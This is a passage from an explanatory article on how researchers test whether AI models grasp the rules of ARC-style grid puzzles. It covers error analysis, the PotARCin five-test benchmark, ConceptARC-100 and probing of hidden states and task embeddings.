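| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 | 22.1% | 1.8% |
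| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 1.1% |

With more effort, GPT-OSS-120B's errors came from rules that were closer in length to the reference program and fit more of the demonstrations. A change in which tasks the model failed can't fully explain this, because extra shortening also fell on the 56 tasks where people and every version of the models made errors, from 29.3 points at low effort to 18.6 at high effort. But the high-effort results leave out enough failures to affect the comparison. Over a third of the model's wrong answers at that setting contained no valid grid, compared with only 2% at low effort.

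The researchers also had Gemini sort the programs by type of mistake. In the most common type, the program performed the right operation but based it on the wrong feature, such as choosing which object to recolour by its position when the intended rule depends on its shape. This type accounted for 45.2% of the reproduced human errors on the training tasks. On the 56 shared tasks, it accounted for 42.6% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low effort, 61.6% at high effort, and 63.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's errors. These figures are approximate, because the whole procedure assigned the right type at most 76% of the time when tested on errors with known causes.

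People and models made similar but distinguishable errors. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human errors from model errors using the changes to the reference programs, and these achieved an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 within tasks. The changes added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors. This difference may be related to models treating the digits that represent colours as numbers, but programs also use arithmetic for sizes and counts, so it isn't direct evidence that models applied rules based on those digits. People and models also tended to fail on different tasks.

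### Right answers remain the harder case

Neither team has compared the stated rules with recovered programs. Researchers could do this by recovering programs from the wrong grids in the ConceptARC study and seeing whether those programs carry out the rules the models stated. Agreement would be strong evidence that the models applied those rules, since the two methods can go wrong in different ways.

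Such a check would still cover only wrong answers. A right grid needs no edits, because the reference program already produces it, so the edits can't reveal an unintended rule that happens to work. In the ConceptARC study, o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for 99 of its 363 right text grids, and LeGris and colleagues' method could not have distinguished these from the other 264. To find out which rule produced a right grid, researchers have to give the model another grid on which the possible rules give different answers.

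## Testing one rule in five different uses

Besides giving a model another grid to solve, researchers can ask it to use the rule in a different way, such as spotting a pair of grids that breaks it. PotARCin, a September 2026 benchmark by Beger and colleagues, tests each rule in five ways. The best of the five models tested drew the right output grid on 89% of tasks but passed all five tests on only 58%. Occasional slips explain part of that gap, because a solver is more likely to make at least one mistake in five tests than in one.

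### Potemkin understanding

The name PotARCin refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person but lacks the concept. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not rhyme.

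The argument starts from why exams work for people. An exam asks only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but people tend to misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which:

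if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation, but this is not guaranteed for a model whose interpretation lies outside H.

To see whether models fail in this way, the team asked seven of them to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example of it. They misclassified about 28% of examples, but the published failure rate is 55% because the team doubled the figure so that pure guessing would score 100%. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticizes the lack of a human baseline, though its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

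It is also uncertain how well the premise about people holds for grid puzzles. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that many people made some of the same errors on ARC tasks, while other errors varied widely. The filtered human data that LeGris and colleagues used contain almost nine different wrong grids per task. Several of these could come from the same misunderstanding with different slips, but people may misunderstand ARC tasks in more ways than the argument assumes.

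### Two published versions of one rule

PotARCin needs two programs for each task. A generator produces new valid examples, and a verifier computes the right output for any valid input. With the verifier, PotARCin can mark answers that nobody prepared in advance, such as a pair of grids the model made up.

Beger and colleagues took most of these programs from earlier projects, which sometimes interpret the same task differently. In the ARC task a85d4709, every grid is three by three and each row has one grey cell and two black ones. The output fills the row with red if the grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) presents generators that stay close to the original examples, so the grids for this task remain three by three. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024)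 describes an earlier set, RE-ARC, which removes any limit that the transformation does not seem to require. In the RE-ARC version of the task, the grids vary in width, and the program divides each row into three regions and chooses the row's colour by which region contains the differently coloured cell.

Both versions fit the demonstrations, as do others. The next table applies three readings to a row of six cells, with regions of equal width.

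| Grey cell's position | By column number | By edge or interior | By region |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Red | Red |
| Second | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Third | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

All three give the same answer when the row has three cells. People who solve the task often describe it by column number or as left, middle and right, and the demonstrations give them no reason to think about wider rows.

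Hodel acknowledges that the true rule of a task "is not well-defined". He wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any new one within three guesses, but he does not guarantee this. Reading a rule more broadly also allows more examples. The three-by-three version of a85d4709 has only 27 possible inputs, while each RE-ARC generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples.

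PotARCin uses ARC-GEN, Moffitt's narrower set of generators. When Beger and colleagues checked the models' programs against RE-ARC's examples instead, accuracy fell to about 3%. This drop is weak evidence about the models, because correct programs also mostly fail on RE-ARC's examples. Moffitt tested programs from a third project, BARC, that carry out the intended transformations. Their success rate was 100% on ARC-GEN's examples and 3.7% on RE-ARC's.

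The verifiers came from RE-ARC and from a Google competition to write the shortest program for each task. Beger and colleagues checked them against each task's original examples, as well as about 250 stored examples and 50 new ones. At least one verifier passed for 394 of the 400 tasks, and the team wrote verifiers for the other six. Some candidates implemented a close variant of the intended rule, which is an easy mistake even for people writing reference programs.

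### The five tests on one task

In every test, the model sees the demonstrations and has to work out the rule. On a85d4709, the tests would go like this:

1. Definition: the model writes a Python program for the rule. The program has to give the right output for the original examples and about 300 more.
2. Classification: the model judges whether each of five new pairs follows the rule, and must get all five right. If the grey cells are on the left, in the middle and on the right, an output of red, yellow and green rows is valid. The same output with red and green swapped is not.
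3. Constrained generation: the model makes up a new pair. It passes if the verifier turns the model's input into the model's output.
4. Editing: the model repairs a corrupted pair. Suppose the grey cells are on the left, left and right, but the output rows are red, yellow and green. The model can turn the yellow row red or move the second grey cell to the middle.
5. Inversion: the model receives only an output and finds an input that would produce it. For green, red and red rows, the grey cells must be on the right, left and left.

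The tests differ in strictness. A program has to work on about 300 examples, while an inversion has to work on one. Editing is looser than its name suggests, because the model may change up to 70% of the cells in each grid. The team observed that models often met the requirements of generation and inversion with the simplest example they could find.

Classification and editing need invalid pairs that still look plausible. The team makes them in five ways and uses the verifier to confirm that each pair breaks the rule. The last column shows how often models wrongly accepted each kind on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks, from the best model to the worst.

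| Kind of corruption | How the team makes it | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Use a wrong output that a person drew for the task | 8% to 31% |
| Corrupted verifier | Remove part of the verifier and run what is left | 2% to 27% |
| Colour flip | Recolour one cell and any connected cells of the same colour | 3% to 40% |
| Retrieval | Take a pair from another task with a similar rule | 2% to 40% |
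| Instance mismatch | Combine an input with the output of a different example | 2% to 18% |

Only the first three kinds appear in the editing test. Human errors were generally the hardest to reject, probably because many come from a sensible but incorrect idea about the rule. A pair counts as invalid if it breaks the official rule, even if it follows another rule that fits the demonstrations.

### Scores on the public tasks

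Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two runs each. They generally used low reasoning effort to limit cost. "All five" is the share of tasks on which a model passed every test in the same run. The last column multiplies the five separate pass rates, which gives the expected share if passing one test were unrelated to passing another.

| Model | Output grid | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five | If independent |
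|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 71.5% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 38.6% | 20.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 76.6% | 20.6% | 8.1% |

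The share of tasks with all five passes is 25 to 52 points below the output-grid score. We should expect a large gap from adding more tests, whether or not the model understands the rules. Given five unrelated ARC tasks, GPT-5.4 would get all five right 42% of the time at its usual success rate, Gemini 56% and MiniMax 21%. Those figures are close to the 46.6%, 58.2% and 20.6% of tasks on which they actually passed all five tests.

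However, results on five tests of the same rule should be more closely correlated than results on five unrelated tasks, because a solver should pass most of the tests if it has found the rule and fail most if it has not. The models did pass all five more often than the independence baseline predicts, by 7 to 19 points. But this could happen just because some tasks are easier than others in every format, so comparing the results with the baseline does not show how well the models understood the rules either.

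The separate scores are more informative. On most tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored within about ten points of their output-grid accuracy. Kimi scored at least as high on each of the five tests as on the ordinary test, so its ordinary score seems to understate what it can do with a rule.

Kimi has the lowest output-grid accuracy of the five models, nearly ten points below MiniMax, but it passed all five tests on almost twice as many tasks as MiniMax. Its lead does not depend on requiring five passes, because its average across the tests is also higher, at 73% against 62%. Kimi's apparent tie with Claude on passing all five tests is less meaningful, because Claude scored higher on each test. Kimi matched Claude on this measure because its passes were concentrated more heavily on the same tasks.

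Both the scores and the ranking could change with more reasoning. When the team ran Claude without its reasoning budget, the share of tasks on which it passed all five tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. The other models ran at low effort or similar settings, and the team did not test how much they would gain from more reasoning.

### Programs that pass the test grid but miss the rule

In a normal ARC test, a program that reproduces every demonstration and the test output would count as a success. PotARCin's extra examples show how often such a program differs from the official rule. According to the published counts, about 74% of the models' programs passed the original examples on the public tasks, but only 68% also passed all the extra ones. About one in 13 programs that passed the original examples therefore failed at least one extra example of the same task.

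The problem was much more common on P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks that the team wrote by hand. Of the programs for these tasks, 26% passed the original examples, but only 13% also passed the rest. So nearly half of the programs that would have succeeded on an ordinary test did not carry out the official rule.

Some of these programs may have expressed the intended concept but mishandled an unusual case, and the generators may sometimes go beyond what the demonstrations justify. Other programs presumably used a correct-unintended rule. Either way, a single test grid did not reveal the difference, which is why some researchers now test each rule on ten inputs. Few failures in the definition test were purely technical. Across both sets, about 85% of the failed programs ran and produced at least one wrong grid, while the rest crashed or did not load.

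### When a model contradicts its own program

Beger and colleagues also compared programs that were right on the demonstrations and the test grid with the same model's answers in other tests. On the public tasks, the program agreed with the other answer 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. The team concludes that models often contradict rules they have correctly formalized.

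However, low agreement is almost guaranteed here. When a model calls a valid pair invalid, a program can agree with it only if the program is also wrong about that pair. The 21.1% figure shows that most of these errors did not come from consistently applying one wrong rule. It does not measure how often models contradict themselves, because it leaves out how often they make such errors.

Those rates were calculated from the published counts. The next table combines the results of all five models on the public tasks. Its last two columns include only answers from cases where the program was right.

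| Type of answer | Wrong overall | Wrong despite a right program | Wrong and in conflict with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one pair | 10% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Making a new pair | 24% | 16.0% | 10.1% |
| Inferring an input | 15% | 10.1% | 4.9% |

Models that wrote a correct program therefore still contradicted it with a wrong answer in other uses of the rule about 5% to 10% of the time. This is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the 21.1% agreement suggests. Error rates were about a third lower when the program was correct than overall, probably partly because those tasks were easier.

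About half of the wrong inversions were consistent with the model's own program. The program turned the proposed input into the requested output, but the official verifier produced something else. In these cases, the model may have correctly applied a rule slightly different from the official one and proposed an input for which the two rules give different outputs, like the six-cell rows in the earlier example.

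The errors were much more common on the new tasks. Even models with a correct program misjudged 19% of pairs, made an invalid new pair 40% of the time and inferred a wrong input 30% of the time. These figures come from only 128 programs, nearly half of them Claude's.

The design also leaves open why the contradictions occur. Each test used a new context window, so the model never saw the program it had written and had to infer the rule again. Since models in the ConceptARC study often changed rules between runs, a contradiction in PotARCin could mean that the model found a different rule the second time, not that it couldn't use the first one. Researchers could check this by giving a model its own correct program before the other four tests. If most of the errors disappeared, the main problem would be inferring the rule reliably rather than using a known rule.

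Mancoridis and colleagues tested for self-contradiction more directly and found large differences between models. They asked a model to produce a valid or invalid example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in about 1.5%. The published scores are double these rates.

### Trying the same rules again

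A model that passes all five tests on a task once may not do so again. GPT-5.4 passed all five on 185 public tasks in its first run and 188 in its second, but only 146 tasks were in both groups. That is 79% of the tasks it passed in the first run.

Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 further on 20 tasks it had passed, excluding those with very simple rules, such as a single rotation. They gave it ten new sets of questions for each task, and it failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 tasks.

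This sounds worse than it is, because ten sets give the model many chances to fail. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the sets on average. If it had an independent 70% chance of passing each set, it would pass all ten on only about one task in 35, but it did so on five of the 20. Its failures were concentrated on some tasks, and it was very reliable on others.

Most of the failures seem to come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from the new questions. In a related experiment, the team repeated the tests ten times on tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed, using the same random seed, which should keep the questions the same. GPT-5.4 still failed at least one of the five tests in 25.5% of trials, compared with 30% of the sets with new questions. The comparison is rough because the generation test became harder in the first experiment, where each valid pair the model made was added to the demonstrations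 and the next pair had to be different.

The programs GPT-5.4 wrote that passed the definition test were reliable, even though the model's other answers were not. In the experiment with new questions, the team kept GPT-5.4's original programs and ran them on up to 10,000 extra examples, and none of the results changed.

The team also used the repeated trials to compare testing a rule in several ways with repeating one kind of test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while five attempts at a single typical test did so in 20.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1 to 10.5 percentage points. Beger and colleagues present this result as the main practical argument for using several tests.

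Part of this advantage is built into the comparison. Suppose a model always passes one test and always fails another. Trying each test once always exposes the failure, but trying one test twice, chosen at random, exposes it only half the time. More generally, if attempts are independent, a mixture of tests exposes at least as many failures as repeating a single test does on average, and it exposes more whenever the tests differ in difficulty. The advantage could therefore appear even if no test revealed anything special about understanding. It also depends heavily on constrained generation, GPT-5.4's least reliable test in this group of tasks. Without that test, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

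Using different tests is still sensible, since nobody knows in advance which one a model will fail. But the experiment covers one model and 20 selected tasks, and it gives little reason to think that using different tests exposes many more failures than repeating the same one.

### New tasks and the missing human comparison

The public tasks favour the models because at least some developers have trained on them. P-ARC avoids that problem. Its tasks involve things like gravity, reflections and finding paths, and a few require completing a sudoku or connecting points with the shortest total length of line. The last two kinds go well beyond the core knowledge Chollet wanted ARC to rely on.

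Scores were much lower on these tasks. Output-grid accuracy ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude, and the models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of tasks. Claude's 8% was eight passes in 100 attempts over two runs, so the exact ranking is not very meaningful. Claude used about twice as many tokens as GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

These results do not show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity. The team informally estimates that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1 but easier than ARC-AGI-2, so models would probably have scored lower even if no developer had trained on either set. Google's ARC-GEN project added generators for 500 ARC-AGI-2 tasks in March 2026, which could make it easier to repeat the five tests on harder public tasks.

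Some of the especially low scores came from the classification test. On P-ARC, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the invalid pairs based on human errors. Claude accepted 65%, which alone would have limited its pass rate on the test to about 36%. Its actual rate was 27%. A model that called every pair invalid would have passed 16% of the time, more often than MiniMax did.

Some of these invalid pairs came from mistakes that team members made while trying the puzzles, and the tasks' creators designed the others. People might therefore accept many of them too, but nobody has checked. The team tested people only by showing each new task to members who had not written it, usually two or three, and kept the task if at least one drew the correct output. These members could try more than once, and they did not take the five tests.

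Without human scores, we do not know how far the models fall short of people who can solve the same puzzles. People would probably find some of the tests tedious, and many could not write the program. They would also remember the rule from one test to the next, while the models had to start again each time. A fair comparison would either let the models keep their notes or give each test to different people.

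## Testing one rule on many grids and looking for it inside the model

A person who understands "inside" can pick out what is inside a square, a ring or a crooked outline. A solver that has a concept should succeed across its instances, while one that relies on a coincidence should fail on some of them. Odouard and Mitchell's *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) proposed testing AI systems this way, by writing many different problems that use the same concept.

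Odouard and Mitchell tested AI programs on many puzzles about the same concept. Two of the programs were neural networks that solve matrix puzzles, in which the solver picks a missing figure from eight options. The networks scored 73% and 89% on a standard test set, but 49% and 62% on 210 new puzzles about sameness, and 44% and 68% on 80 about progression, although their training had covered both concepts. Odouard and Mitchell also wrote variations on two ARC tasks that the runner-up in an early ARC competition had solved. That program solved 4 of 14 variations on top and bottom, and 1 of 12 on boundaries. These ARC samples are very small, and the researchers had not yet tried the new problems on people. ConceptARC applied the same idea a year later, with ten tasks per concept.

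### Building tasks from parts

Writing many more tasks by hand would take too long, so Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that assembles them from three parts. A layout sets up the input scene, a selector picks the objects or regions to change, and an action changes them. One layout has a hollow yellow rectangle and some red dots. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the task is about inside and outside. If the selector instead picks the objects above a reference object, the task is about above and below.

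Eight of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, including those two, mainly limit which selectors the program may use. The other eight, such as copying and counting, mainly limit which actions it may use. The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 tasks for each concept, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs.

A wrong rule is far less likely to succeed by luck on ten test inputs than on three. In the earlier example of three-digit rows, taking the second smallest number would give the right answer on all ten random rows only once in 59,049 times. But extra grids don't help when a wrong rule relies on a coincidence that the program builds into every grid, and they help little when it relies on features that usually accompany the concept.

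The team checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the demonstrations left it ambiguous. A second check found problems in four of the 1,600 tasks. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts named the right one for 96.75% of tasks, so a person can usually recognize what a task is meant to test. The study has no scores for people solving the tasks.

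### Solving one grid and solving all ten

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate of the eight open models in the study, solving 63.5% of test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93.2% of tasks but all ten on only 23.2%. The table compares these results with two extreme cases that have the same average accuracy.

| Case | At least one input right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
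| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |
| Every input has an independent 63.5% chance | Over 99.9% | About 1% |
| The model solves all of a task's inputs or none | 63.5% | 63.5% |

The second row comes from raising 0.635 to the tenth power. Qwen3.5-27B solved whole tasks far more often than that, so its successes clustered by task, though some clustering would occur just because some tasks are easier. But on 70% of tasks it got some inputs right and others wrong, averaging about 5.8 out of ten on those tasks.

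If a model passes some of ten grids and fails others, one explanation is that its rule is only partly correct. For example, Gemini's rule for inside and outside recoloured cells that touched open background, which works on thin shapes but fails on thick ones.

A model might also know the rule but make mistakes in drawing the grid. If it drew one grid in 20 wrong, it would get all ten right only 60% of the time. But most of its failures would be scores of nine out of ten, so drawing mistakes would have to be very common to bring the average down to 5.8.

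As in PotARCin, the model also had to infer the rule again for each test input, so it may have found different rules for different grids. Repeating the same inputs would help to separate these explanations. If the model fails on the same grids every time, its rule is probably incomplete, and if the failures vary between runs, it is making occasional mistakes or changing rules. Mondorf and colleagues ran every input three times but report only averages across the runs.

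Faulty test inputs are unlikely to explain much of the inconsistency, because on 68.9% of tasks at least one of the models solved all ten inputs.

Performance also varied with the concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of inputs right on tasks about the centre, but only 40% on order, 36% on same and different, and 33% on counting. On the original ConceptARC tasks, it got 96% on same and different and 91% on counting. A solver with a general concept of sameness should not lose 60 percentage points when the tasks change. Mondorf and colleagues judge the new tasks to be no harder than the old ones, and suspect that some models saw the old ones in training. For counting, the format may also matter, because the new tasks draw the count as coloured stripes over the input grid, while the old ones usually show it as a separate bar.

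### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can test whether a solver's success depends on a feature by varying only that feature and keeping the rule fixed. Nishat and colleagues did this with grid size. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on grids of up to 15 by 15. It then solved 68.5% of new grids within that size limit but only 24.3% of larger ones with the same rules. The longer answers that larger grids require cannot be the main reason for the drop, because the same model solved 65% of the larger grids after training on large grids.

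They also tested a second Qwen model with two answer formats. It solved 33.7% of tasks when it wrote the output grid directly and 59.0% when it wrote a program to produce the grid. A program applies a rule exactly, so the model may get some grids wrong because it misapplies rules it can express. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the researchers trained the model separately for each format, and writing code may also help it find the rule.

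### What more demonstrations do

Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, the small vision network by Hu and colleagues, from scratch on the demonstrations in ConceptARC-100. With three demonstrations per task, VARC solved 17.6% of the test inputs and all ten inputs on 2% of tasks. With 24 demonstrations per task, it solved 77.4% of the same inputs and all ten on 58.3% of tasks. If its errors were independent, VARC would have fully solved only about 8% of tasks at that accuracy, so it came much closer than Qwen3.5-27B to solving each task either completely or not at all.

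Extra demonstrations eliminate more of the rival rules. They also give the network more practice at drawing the outputs, so some of the improvement may come from that practice rather than from better rules. Twenty-four demonstrations is eight times what an ordinary ARC-style task provides, and much more experience than Chollet wanted solvers to need.

Language models read demonstrations in a prompt instead of training on them, and may not benefit in the same way. When Nishat and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to four, two of their models improved by 10 to 15 points, but a third fell from 43.6% to 23.4%. The researchers suggest the third model may handle long inputs badly.

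### Reading the model's activity before it answers

Researchers using test grids can only infer a model's rule from its answers. If the model is open, they can also examine the numbers it computes while producing those answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token.

Mondorf and colleagues read the hidden state at the closing bracket of the third demonstration's output grid. At that point the model has processed all the demonstrations but has not yet received the test input or begun to reason in words. To reduce the influence of particular grids, they generated eight sets of demonstrations for each task and averaged the eight hidden states. They then subtracted the average over all tasks.

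The next step was to measure whether tasks with the same label have similar hidden states. Take a task i, a task j with the same label and a task k with a different one. The separation probability is the chance that j is closer to i than k is:

P[d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ)]

Here h is a task's averaged hidden state and d is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Ties count as half. A value of 50% means the label is unrelated to which tasks are close together, and 100% means tasks with the same label are always closer than tasks with different labels.

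The team calculated this for four labels: layout, selector, action and concept. In Qwen3.5-27B's early layers, tasks with the same layout were the most similar. In later layers, tasks with the same action were the most similar, and this effect peaked at layer 39. The table gives the values at that layer and for VARC, which learns a separate list of numbers for each task.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
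|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Three other language models followed a similar pattern, with peaks for action between 68% and 70%.

Tasks with the same action might simply look alike. To test this, the team described each demonstration by 30 visual features, such as grid size, colour proportions and the number of changed cells, and compared only tasks j and k that had the same layout type and similar features. Under the strictest version of this control, Qwen3.5-27B's peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Visual features alone gave 60.0%. The measured features therefore don't fully explain the similarity, though the team may have missed others.

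VARC's groups are easier to interpret. One contains tasks from several concepts that all make objects grow outward by a cell. Within it, tasks that expand objects inside a container are separate from tasks that expand objects outside one. VARC groups these tasks first by operation, then more finely by the designers' concept.

So both models group tasks more by operation than by the concepts the designers wanted to test. Eight of the concepts are operations, so the two labels partly overlap. But the pattern also holds for the other eight, where Qwen3.5-27B's separation by action reached 76%. The models may still understand those concepts. People might also see more in common between two recolouring tasks than between a recolouring task and a deletion task that both involve containers, but nobody has made the same measurement on people.

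The weak result for selectors may matter more, because the selector contains the concept in tasks about inside, above or same. Many unintended rules go wrong at this step, for example by selecting a shape for its density instead of its position in a pile. When LeGris and colleagues analysed errors by the same Qwen model, the most common error was applying the right operation based on the wrong feature. The hidden-state results are consistent with that pattern but don't explain it, because the selector labels are broad and the model may work out which objects to change only once it starts reasoning.

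### A learned code for each rule

VARC makes it easier to look for the rule in one place. For each task, it learns a list of 512 numbers, called a task embedding, which goes into the network along with the input grid. The same grid can appear in tasks with different rules, so the embedding is supposed to specify which rule to apply.

Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* that VARC can solve tasks without using its task embedding. To solve a new task, VARC normally starts with a random embedding and adjusts both the embedding and the network's 18 million parameters to fit the demonstrations. The embedding often stayed close to its random start, and preventing it from changing hardly lowered the score.

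The researchers then changed the procedure. They first adjusted only the embedding, which makes up less than 0.01% of the parameters, and then only the network. The table shows how well the embeddings from each procedure identified the task or its rule.

| What the embedding had to identify | Chance | Usual procedure | Embedding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ARC-AGI-1 task seen in training, among the five closest | 1.3% | 6.5% | 86.3% |
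| The concept of a ConceptARC task | 6.2% | 21.3% | 60.6% |
| Which of 15 known rules a new task follows | 6.7% | 11.3% | 100% |

Despite this difference, the two procedures solved almost the same share of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks with one attempt, 48.8% and 49.5%. Two procedures can therefore score almost equally even when one produces an embedding that identifies the rule and the other's is almost uninformative. The usual procedure may still record the rule in the 18 million parameters it adjusts, where this test would not find it.

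In another experiment, VARC trained on 57 simple tasks that either moved a coloured cell or changed its colour. The test tasks did both. VARC solved none of them when the researchers adjusted only the embedding, even though the ten training tasks with the closest embeddings always included both the correct move and the correct colour change. When the researchers adjusted everything, VARC solved nearly all the test tasks, but the closest ten never included both. A solver can therefore represent the parts of a rule correctly but fail to apply them together, much as language models sometimes state the intended rule but draw the wrong grid.

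On tasks that moved a cell by a fixed distance, VARC could usually handle an unfamiliar move between those it had trained on, but not one beyond them. In one case, it had learned to move a cell one and three steps to the right, but the researchers could find no embedding that moved it four. A person who understood the rule as a distance would have no such difficulty. Testing only within the familiar range would not reveal this difference.

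### Whether models use what researchers find

Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A model's hidden states may group tasks by operation even if the model doesn't use that grouping to answer.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It studied how four language models represent relations such as "opposite of" in English, in another language and in multiple-choice questions. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, represented a relation in much the same way in every format. In each model, the five heads that did this most consistently were all different from the five that had the largest effect on the model's answers.

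The format-independent heads still had some influence. The researchers gave a model a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with the word "salty", then added activity taken from multiple-choice questions about opposites. Activity from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points, while activity from the heads that normally drive answers mostly made the model produce an opening bracket, as if it were answering a multiple-choice question. But the format-independent heads had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Likewise, a model could group tasks neatly by operation even if that grouping played only a small part in producing its answers.

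For very simple rules, there is direct evidence that models use an abstract representation. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama3-70B sequences of three arbitrary tokens. In some prompts the third token repeated the first (ABA), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). After two examples, the model completed a third with 95% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of individual heads from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with the other, and measured

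effect = preference after copying − preference before copying

where "preference" is the model's raw score for the answer the copied activity should produce, minus its score for the original answer. Three groups of heads stood out. Heads in early layers represent each token by its role, A or B, heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers find the token that has that role. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports heads with the same signs of role abstraction in the first layer of another model.

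*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used the same rules to study what examples contribute. Google's Gemma 2-2B completed ABA sequences correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. When Wessel copied the activity of all three groups of heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. With no examples at all, copying from the middle and later groups raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and the same prompt produced A or B depending on which rule the copied activity came from. In a Llama model, activity from the middle group worked about equally well when the two prompts shared no tokens, so it seems to represent the rule independently of the tokens. But these rules are far simpler than most ARC-style tasks and involve no objects or competing features.

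Reasoning models may also develop their representations as they work. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions, so "pick up" might become "attack". Over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the hidden states for different names of the same action became more alike. Inserting these later representations near the start of new attempts raised accuracy by up to ten points for some sets of words, but by much less on average. Even random noise helped when added to early layers, probably because it weakened the words' misleading ordinary meanings. The study covers one model and one kind of puzzle, but it suggests that reading hidden states before any reasoning, as in ConceptARC-100, could miss abstractions that form later.

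Copying activity between prompts could also help researchers identify the rule behind a correct answer on ARC-style tasks, since the output grid alone cannot reveal it. Researchers could write one set of demonstrations that fits both "take the middle cell" and "take the second smallest number", and other sets that fit only one of these rules. They could then check which unambiguous set produces hidden states closest to those from the ambiguous set. If copying the activity for the middle-cell rule into the ambiguous prompt changed the answer on the row 7 3 9 from 7 to 3, the model must have originally relied on something else. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers could use it on open models such as Qwen3.5-27B but not on o3, Claude or Gemini.

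## The rules models form in interactive puzzle games

In a game, a model can try something and watch the result, so it can collect evidence against its own wrong rules. An ordinary ARC-style task doesn't allow this. For example, a solver choosing between "take the middle cell" and "take the second smallest number" could tell the rules apart by seeing what happens to the row 7 3 9, but it has no way to test that row. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that test whether models can collect and use such evidence, in March 2026. The best model scored 0.5% at launch, and by November another had scored 100%.

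### Games without instructions

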